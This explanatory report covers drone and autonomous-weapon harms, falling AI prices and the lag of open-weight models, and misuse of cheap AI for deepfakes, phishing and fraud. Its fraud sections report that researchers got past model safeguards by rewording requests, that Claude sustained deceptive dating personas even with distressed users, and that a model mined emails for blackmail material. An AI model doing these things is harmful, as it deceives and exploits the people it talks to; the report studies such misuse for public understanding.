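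Larry Lewis, an analyst, based the military study on classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes his finding that drones were about ten times as likely as manned aircraft to harm civilians per engagement, but harmed about as many civilians per incident. An engagement is presumably any attack, and an incident is an attack that harmed civilians.

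Lewis compared aircraft in the same war, which removes many differences between places, but drone and manned-aircraft crews may have worked differently. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), the American commander had recently ordered measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations, and the number of drone strikes was rising steeply. In The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013), Sarah Holewinski, a campaigner for civilians, blamed the way forces used the technology more than the technology itself.

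#### Comparing one war with another

Zenko and Wolf compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with manned air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and concluded that a drone strike was about thirty times as likely to kill a civilian. Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog on international politics, objected that the strikes differed in setting as well as aircraft.

In a more detailed criticism, Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Zenko and Wolf had counted bombs in the manned campaigns but strikes in the drone campaigns, and that one strike can involve several missiles. The South China Morning Post gives their figures for Afghanistan as 1,214 civilians killed by 24,848 bombs, or about one for every 21 bombs. If a typical strike had used three bombs, the same data would mean one civilian death for every seven strikes.

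The other main criticism concerned the Pentagon's very low count of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon acknowledged 55 when an independent monitoring group reported 1,595, or 29 times as many. The Pentagon's revised figures still implied only 119 civilian deaths in 12,354 American air strikes, or one death per 104 strikes, according to Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan*. But Zenko and Wolf had averaged the official and independent estimates, so the low official count could have distorted their result by no more than a factor of about two.

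Just Security then compared the campaigns strike by strike for 2014 to 2016, leaving out the early Obama years, when drones had caused most of their civilian casualties. Civilian casualties per strike were 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, where manned aircraft flew most of the strikes. In Afghanistan in the same years, drones flew most of the missions but manned aircraft caused most of the civilian casualties. Lewis had found the reverse for 2010–11. Both findings could be right, since drone crews seem to have become more careful between the two periods.

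The best evidence that rules matter comes from *Double Standards* (2021), a study of the American requirement for "near certainty" that a strike would harm no civilians. In Pakistan, the requirement reduced civilian deaths by an estimated 12 a month, or two per strike, and prevented about 320 civilian casualties in all. The method relies on a sharp break when the policy took effect, so anything else that changed then could distort the estimate. Still, strikes could become safer without better aircraft or missiles.

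#### More strikes, and in new places

SATP's *The Ethics of Drone Warfare* reports that drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas went from one every 40 days under President George W. Bush to one every four days under Obama. For the rate of civilian deaths to stay the same, each strike would have had to kill a tenth as many civilians. The article also reports that the Pentagon's drone fleet grew 13-fold in nine years.

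Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* that greater use of drones outside war zones did not save lives by replacing deadlier attacks, because the realistic alternative to a drone strike was no strike. The United States used drones in populated areas where no other weapon would have been acceptable. Cruise missiles are less accurate and hard to use in secret, and firing them into a town would almost certainly break the law. If so, every civilian killed by these drone strikes was an additional death.

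Andresen's argument depends on what commanders would have done without drones, which nobody can observe. They sometimes used other weapons instead. In 2009 a cruise missile fired from a ship killed 41 civilians in Yemen, according to a Human Rights Watch count that Just Security cites. Pakistan's army might also have attacked some of the same militants on the ground, causing civilian casualties. But it is hard to believe that the United States would have sent piloted jets or cruise missiles into Pakistan every four days for years, so a large share of the drone strikes probably did not replace other attacks.

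A drone also exposes no pilot to capture or death, which removes one of the usual reasons for restraint. A contributor to Article 36's *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017) warns that states with drones have argued for looser legal limits, for example on what counts as an "imminent" attack that justifies self-defence. Other governments that buy drones can then rely on those looser limits, and the American "near certainty" rule does not bind them. Strikes may also lead to more strikes. Airwars describes a later study of Pakistan in which Lewis concluded that civilian deaths were fuelling threats to the United States.

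### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person ordering each attack. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known humanitarian argument for such weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, or because they have seconds to decide whether someone is a threat. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the evidence is clear. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

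Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians. He argues only that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers in limited roles, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that any major military power could mass-produce autonomous weapons cheaply because they need no rare or expensive materials. The researchers expected the weapons to reach black markets, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. They called the weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

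Arkin and the signatories could both be right, because he is arguing about the harm from each attack and they are arguing about how many weapons there will be and who will own them. His argument applies to an army that wants to obey the law and installs software to help it do so. A warlord who gets the same robot can remove the governor, and a robot that feels no anger will also carry out a massacre that some soldiers would refuse to commit.

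#### How much like a Kalashnikov?

The hardware of an autonomous weapon may spread less easily than the rifle did. Batteries and electronics age, and many of these weapons destroy themselves when they attack, so old stocks would not build up in the same way. But anyone who obtains a copy of the software can reproduce it for almost nothing and install it on any suitable drone.

Some critics of the letter replied that a ban would bind only people who obey the law. The journalist Evan Ackerman argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the technology was already too easy to obtain for a treaty to stop it, and that engineers should concentrate on making armed robots behave ethically. But armed groups got most of their rifles and missiles from states, directly or indirectly, so a treaty that kept law-abiding states from mass-producing armed robots would also reduce the supply to everyone else. It would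 do much less to limit weapons that people can assemble themselves.

Other critics pointed out that many autonomous systems are neither simple nor cheap. A warship's automatic air defences cost millions and need a trained crew. In 2024 Paul O'Neill and colleagues at RUSI, a British defence think tank, divided autonomous weapons into home-made, off-the-shelf and specialised systems. These categories make the Kalashnikov comparison easier to judge. To make a weapon at home, a group has to combine a commercial drone with targeting software. The parts are cheap, but getting them to work together takes skill. Governments can hardly restrict the parts because they have many ordinary uses. Specialised systems are expensive to buy and maintain, and most armed groups would struggle to use one, as the Taliban did with American attack aircraft.

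The letter's warning applies best to off-the-shelf weapons. Like the Kalashnikov, they would be mass-produced and require little of the buyer. But their manufacturer could refuse to sell to some customers or build in a way to disable stolen units. Regulators therefore have more ways to control these weapons than they have to control parts for home-made drones.

Nobody has yet been able to test Arkin's claim on a large scale. Activists say armed drones have already chosen and struck targets on their own in some conflicts, but widespread use has not begun, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Evidence on harm per attack would have to come from armies, which have little reason to publish their mistakes.

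#### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

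The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because states now have a deadline and a drafting task, but any one of them can still block a binding text.

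Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to try a new process outside the convention. Governments negotiated the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the most likely mass producers, and armed groups might later get weapons from their stocks.

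### Which claims survived

Gatling's prediction failed, and Arkin's remains untested. Narrower versions of the claims for Tasers and drones held up. Chicago officers suffered fewer injuries once they had Tasers, although the evidence does not show that they shot fewer people. American drone strikes became less deadly to civilians, and by 2014–16 they compared reasonably well with manned strikes. But the United States probably carried out many more drone strikes than it would have carried out air strikes without drones.

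In both cases, one organisation chose the users, kept records and could change the rules when the results were bad. The Chicago department could make every officer with a Taser retrain, and the US government could order drone crews to wait until they were nearly certain. Gatling had no such power over the armies that bought his gun. A state that exports autonomous weapons may have that power over the first buyer, but probably not over whoever gets the weapons after that.

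Control of this kind lowers the harm per use more reliably than it limits the number of uses, because the organisation in charge may want to use the weapon more. It also tends to protect the weapon's users before the people it is used on. Chicago officers gained from the Taser whether they used it instead of a gun or instead of talking, and drone crews were safe however many strikes they flew. The people they targeted gained only when the new weapon replaced a more harmful one.

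## How fast is AI getting cheaper, and who gains access?

Three things limit who can use an AI system for a given job. Somebody must train a good enough model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Somebody must pay for the computation each time the model does the job, which may cost less than a cent. The user also needs enough skill to set the job and act on the result. A person can avoid the training cost by using a model that somebody else has trained.

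The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance has fallen fast. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the cost of training the best model has risen. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

Skill is harder to price, because nobody sells it separately. How far a model gets without help is one sign of how much skill its user still needs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, stalled about a third of the way through, although the network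 had no active defenders. A novice using that model would complete the early steps with little skill of their own, but would then need an expert or a better model. In the condition *v* > *p* + *t* + *m* + *qF*, a model like this lowers *t*, the cost of training the user, as well as *p*, the price.

### What a fixed ability costs to use

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of inference prices. They used the Internet Archive to recover the lowest token prices on the market between April 2024 and October 2025, and multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used on a standard test to get the cost of running the whole test. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

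To separate falling prices from rising quality, they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error,

where *t* is the date. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price for a model with a given score. If it is −1.6, for example, the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.6, or about five, each year. Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

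| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software estimate uses only 13 observations, and its interval includes a rise in price. The falls were smaller on all three tests when they included the models they had left out.

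The price of models in the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for those in the lowest group. When the data began, the best models answered only about half of the questions correctly, so the trend for the highest group must cover a shorter period and may not last. Still, it suggests that a new ability is expensive mainly in its first year or so.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, and removing that effect leaves a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms. This estimate is rough because it assumes that hosting companies' profit margins stayed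 about the same. If they cut their margins to win customers, algorithms contributed less.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 today. After two years it would cost $10 if prices fell tenfold a year, and about $111 if they fell threefold, as they might if chips and profit margins stopped contributing to the decline. Someone willing to pay $50 would wait about 16 months in the first case and almost three years in the second. Both rates eventually bring the task within reach of most people, but the slower one gives a regulator or a bank about twice as long to prepare.

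### Why some estimates are much higher

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had earlier found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. It followed the price of the cheapest model that reached each of many performance levels, such as matching GPT-4, on six tests.

The two ends of the range, 9-fold and 900-fold a year, come from similar price cuts over different lengths of time. In June 2023, matching that month's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test cost $3.25 per million tokens. Eighteen months later, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 matched it for $0.12, a 27-fold fall, or 9-fold a year. Matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 in May 2024, and seven months later Phi 4 did so for $0.12, a fall of about 60-fold. Epoch fitted a line to four models and extended it to a full year to get roughly 900-fold, a fall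 nobody had observed over a year.

Epoch found that the fastest trends all began after January 2024 and was unsure whether they would persist. It measured the price per token and excluded reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and counted all the tokens the models used, which is one reason their estimate is lower. The cost of the whole task is the better measure of who can afford it.

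### Why the best models are still expensive

The price of a fixed level of ability fell, but the cost of running a test on then-current models stayed level or rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. Developers had offset the savings by making their models larger and using more computation per question.

List prices show a similar split. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), Du found that prices halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, but showed almost no steady trend among flagship models. Part of this difference arises because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that leaves the group.

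AI developers' prices varied widely in late 2026. The prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI's developer site and help pages. The table also includes the price of Claude Fable 5.2 given earlier. The last column shows the cost of a job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
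|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.015 |

Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra. OpenAI also takes 40% off some models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for background work if customers can wait up to eight hours for it. Developers also cut the price of existing models. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The old prices were $1 and $6, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

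The price per token of top models has fallen much less. By Epoch AI's average of input and output prices, which gives input three times the weight, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra costs $20. The price has roughly halved in three and a half years, though the newer model is far more capable. Answers have also become longer. In 2025 Epoch reported that reasoning models' average output was growing fivefold a year. If a model costs half as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, each answer costs two and a half times as much.

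People who don't have to worry about the cost of AI use a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. These researchers are not typical users, but their behaviour suggests that demand is far from its limit and that lower prices could greatly increase use.

### More developers, and better leaders

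The access effect and the performance effect, which Pilz and colleagues describe for training, follow from a short formula. The performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computation and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. Either change lowers the *i* needed for a given *p* (the access effect) and raises the *p* that a given *i* buys (the performance effect).

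The developers that spend the most therefore tend to reach a new ability first. If the ability is dangerous, they have some time to warn people and build defences before anyone else can train a model with it. That time is valuable only if a better model helps the defender. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model always helps, since even a very capable protein model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had helped to design.

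The simple version of the model assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. The largest developers have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead is larger than the simple version implies. Relaxing the third assumption has the opposite effect and matters more for the general public, because someone who could never afford to train a model can rent one by the token or download one for free.

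### Do cheap models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that even developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises their argument in a research brief, *AI* (2026). They compare a "meek" model, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with a leading model whose budget starts at the same amount and grows 3.6-fold each year. They measure performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

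Loss cannot fall below a certain minimum, and each further reduction takes more computation than the last. Suppose, using invented rates, that better chips and algorithms cut the meek model's avoidable loss (the part above that minimum) by 20% a year, while extra spending raises the leader's cut to 35%. If both start at 100, they reach 51 and 27 after three years, a gap of 24. After ten years they reach 10.7 and 1.3, a gap of 9.4. The leader stays ahead, but its lead eventually shrinks because there is less avoidable loss left to remove.

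The argument is weakest where it infers ability from loss. Pilz and colleagues note that a model's abilities can appear abruptly while its loss improves smoothly, so a small difference in loss could separate a model that can do a job from one that can't. The MIT researchers also accept that their result may not hold if developers train on synthetic data that lets models do more than imitate people, or if models compete directly with one another. Hacking is such a contest, since an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender missed.

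The evidence so far is mixed on whether more accessible models are catching up with the leading ones. In Epoch's 2025 data, models small enough to run on a home computer gained 125 points a year on a public ranking based on users' votes, while leading models gained 80. But the best open-weight models have not steadily closed the gap with the best closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

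Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests into one score. It estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For the four-month figure, an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI found that the leading score had been rising by 14 points a year.

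Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Some closed developers also don't release their strongest models. Physicists report a larger gap in practice. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a usual estimate of six months to a year and finds open models noticeably less useful for general work in theoretical physics.

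In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026, though it should be longer for work that the usual tests don't cover well.

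Users who accept the lag can save a lot of money. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, at its developer's advertised prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also supports this, though only weakly, by citing one programmer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

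### What runs on a home computer

Some users want a model on their own machine, where no company can see what they ask. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about 12 months in a ranking based on users' votes. Developers often tune small models to particular tests, so 12 months is probably closer to the lag a user would notice.

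The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The card has about 30 gigabytes, and a compressed model takes up roughly half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. Epoch set aside 2 gigabytes for overheads and 6.6 for the text in use, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models need more space for their long outputs. If the text takes up 15 gigabytes, as Epoch thinks it might, the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

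A newer comparison shows a similar lag, 11 months. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba offered a model with 35 billion parameters that scored 144.9 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model of March 2025. The score is uncertain by several points. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to fit a gaming card would probably do slightly worse.

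The strongest open-weight models are too big for this. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and would need at least twelve such cards, which would cost up to $30,000. A small company or a criminal group could afford that, but most individuals would rent computing power or pay a hosting company by the token.

### Copying a model and making a rifle

A person who shares an AI model still has it, unlike someone who sells a replica Kalashnikov, which cost about $40 to make in China. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 360 gigabytes when compressed, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and the thousandth copy costs no more than the first. A government can reduce the number of missiles in circulation by buying them back, but buying back a copy of a model would achieve nothing because the seller could keep another.

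Unlike missiles and rifles, which eventually wear out, a model file works as well after ten years as on the first day, provided some computer can still run it. It may become less useful if its targets improve. For example, an old model that is good at finding software flaws is less useful once newer models have found the same flaws and engineers have fixed them.

Copying a model's file is free, but every use takes chips and electricity, so somebody who wants to run a large model millions of times still needs a lot of hardware or money. A government can count chips and restrict their sale, which it can't do with files.

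A company that hosts a closed model can shut it down quickly, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that download sites can still remove such a model, which deters many casual users with bad intentions. If open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones, though, withdrawing a dangerous closed model may delay the spread of its abilities by only about six months.

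## Who misuses AI now that it is cheap?

By late 2026 a person who wanted to misuse AI could rent a capable model for a few cents or download one for free. How much harm this adds depends on who had been held back before, and whether by lack of money, lack of skill or something else. The answers are rather different for fraud, computer intrusion and sexual images made without consent.

### Sexual images made without consent

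People used photo-editing software to make fake sexual pictures of real women long before AI image generators existed, but making a convincing picture took skill and patience. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator released in 2022, removed much of the work. Its training data contained few pictures of any one person who was not famous, so users began to train small add-ons on photographs of one particular person.

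*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined what it takes to make an add-on and how many exist. Some makers used as few as 20 photographs. One online tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card provides. Before 2024 this kind of training was expensive and hard to control, and few people did it. Anyone who downloads a finished add-on doesn't need to do any training.

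Researchers found 34,439 add-ons labelled "celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them. One account had uploaded 975, while half had uploaded just one each. A fairly small group of hobbyists was therefore supplying a much larger audience, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Tips on the site totalled roughly $1,500, or four cents per add-on, so hardly anyone can have been uploading them for the tips.

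Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a company released Flux, a free image generator, and almost 2,400 new add-ons appeared that December. Stable Diffusion had already been free for two years, so the price (*p*) stayed at zero and can't explain the jump. Flux made better pictures, which raised the tool's value to its user (*v*), and was easier to adapt, which reduced the effort of learning to use it (*t*).

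Nearly all the victims are women. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 2,083 add-ons that depicted real people and judged that 96% depicted women. Film stars and singers were the most popular, but more than 1,000 of the "celebrity" add-ons had labels mentioning Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The count of add-ons is good, but it is a poor guide to the number of sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "celebrity" add-ons had the label "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai forbids sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid those labels, and the true share of sexual add-ons could be much higher. Downloads are just as hard to interpret, because one person may download fifty add-ons, one add-on may produce thousands of pictures or none, and nobody counts what people share in private groups.

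#### Schools

Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys of young people. In the United States, 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person) depicting someone associated with their school. In the United Kingdom, 13% of teenagers had experienced one in some way. Neither figure is the share of pupils who appear in such images. In a school of 1,000, one image would produce the American figure if 150 pupils heard about it.

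Still, the surveys suggest that the victims now include people whom no skilled hobbyist would have targeted. The surveys don't establish who made the pictures, but classmates are the most likely makers, since few strangers have any reason to target an unknown teenager. A classmate may act on a passing motive, such as spite or a dare, and an evening of fiddly work would deter most people with such a motive. If so, easier tools have changed the mix of users more for this misuse than for any other, though police or school records that identify the maker would be better evidence.

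#### What the hosting sites can do

Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no add-ons there for realistic pictures of children. But it hosted more than 34,000 add-ons for making pictures of named people, nearly all of them apparently adults. Its rules applied more to the displayed pictures than to the models that produced them, so an uploader could comply by choosing an inoffensive sample picture.

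Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, forbids content that depicts people without their consent. It still hosted almost 200 such add-ons in December 2024, probably because it relied on complaints. Checking uploads can evidently keep some material out.

### Fraud

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Fraudsters once had to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and researching a few people carefully. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI removes the need to choose.

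The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record who clicked on a link. Each person received one of four kinds of email, chosen at random.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
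| Researched and written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues had AI search the web for information about each person and write the phishing email without human help. Studies a year earlier had found that AI needed such help to do as well as experts. The information it gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers got past the models' safeguards with simple rewording, and the models never refused to research a target.

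Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 73%. The AI may have been noticeably better or worse than the experts, but the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be due to chance. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, so the study did not compare the AI with a person who had studied each target. Victims lose no money just by clicking, so the study measures how many people a fraudster could interest rather than how many would lose money.

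#### What a message costs

Published estimates of the cost of a tailored phishing email have not fallen steadily. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimates that a criminal could produce 1,000 emails in under two hours for $10, or one cent each. *SpearBot* (2024) gives 13 to 15 cents per email, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives 0.2 to 0.4 cents. SpearBot revised each email repeatedly, using up to 7,600 tokens per email. The 2024 and 2026 papers both assume token prices of $10 per million for input and $30 per million for output, so the later estimate is lower because it uses fewer tokens per email, not because AI became cheaper. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, SpearBot's 15-cent email would cost about 0.2 cents.

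Recent price cuts matter little to fraudsters. Someone who would pay $3 for a thousand tailored emails would almost certainly have paid $10 in 2023. The large saving was in labour, and it came with the first models that could do the work. If a person takes 20 minutes to research and write to one target, a thousand targets take more than 300 hours. Further price cuts will attract few new fraudsters by making messages cheaper to write, because writing them already costs almost nothing.

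Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. People with long lists of targets gain the most, and only after they have recovered the cost of building the system. The experts' results showed that one well-judged email sent to everybody works about as well when the group is small and similar. So the economics seem to favour organised fraudsters over beginners. The people at greater risk are those whom criminals would not previously have spent 20 minutes targeting.

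Defenders can use the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is acceptable. A filter that wrongly blocked 15% of genuine mail, which no office would tolerate, would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test. Heiding and colleagues think AI increases attackers' incentives far more than it helps defenders.

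#### A dating service staffed by AI

Conversation used to be the expensive part of romance fraud because a person had to write each reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation the company shut down, in which a studio based in China used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps advertised as having only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users in the United States paid for more messages after using up an allowance. If one worker can write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 workers to send that many in the same time.

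The business employed roughly one real person for every three AI personas, to handle video calls and other things that Claude could not do. It was organised and had developers, and AI let it grow far beyond what its payroll could have supported.

The case also shows a weakness in checking AI one use at a time. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, which many people knowingly enjoy. The conversations did not show the billing or the false advertising. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A reviewer who rated the messages one by one would have passed most of them.

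#### How good the figures are

Anthropic's figure of 25,000 is the number of people the personas reached. It doesn't measure how much money they lost, and some may have lost none. It also covers only one operation over two weeks, so nobody can scale it up to a national total.

Official complaint figures cover a whole country but include every kind of phishing, whether or not it involved AI. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so AI is unlikely to account for most of the rise. Most victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, and many never complain. People may also report more readily than they used to, which would raise the figures with no change in crime.

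### Why most computers were not worth attacking

Millions of people have weak passwords and outdated software, and most of them never lose anything to a hacker. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, offered an economic explanation, which is that many people escape because attacking them does not pay. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use similar reasoning to predict what language models will change. For a criminal who wants money,

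value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal makes $2 on average from each user of a program. A well-protected program with 10 million users costs $1 million to break, which leaves a profit of $19 million. One with 10,000 users costs only $50,000 to break, but the criminal makes $20,000 from it and so loses $30,000. Because the cost of breaking a program doesn't fall in proportion to its number of users, the small program is protected more by its size than by its makers' defenses.

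If an AI model reduces the cost of breaking the small program to $500, the attack earns $19,500. A criminal who repeats it against a thousand such programs makes slightly more than by attacking the famous one. Everyone who relied on being too unimportant to attack loses that protection, even if their own software and habits haven't changed.

Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about what criminals do once they have broken into a victim's computer. Ransomware locks the victim's files and demands payment. Criminals treat every victim alike because studying each one would take too long, even though many people would pay more to keep a secret than to recover their files. To test whether a model could find such secrets, the researchers gave it half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. Without human help, it found blackmail material, including an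 executive's affair with another employee. It also found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, and made fewer mistakes.

The search for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with a cheap model, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The model's cost was 40 to 67 cents per employee. If prices have kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same search would now cost between one and six cents per employee.

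Unreliable models are good enough for this kind of crime. If a tenth of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income. A hospital could not accept that error rate. Errors that rule AI out for many lawful jobs therefore do little to prevent its criminal use.

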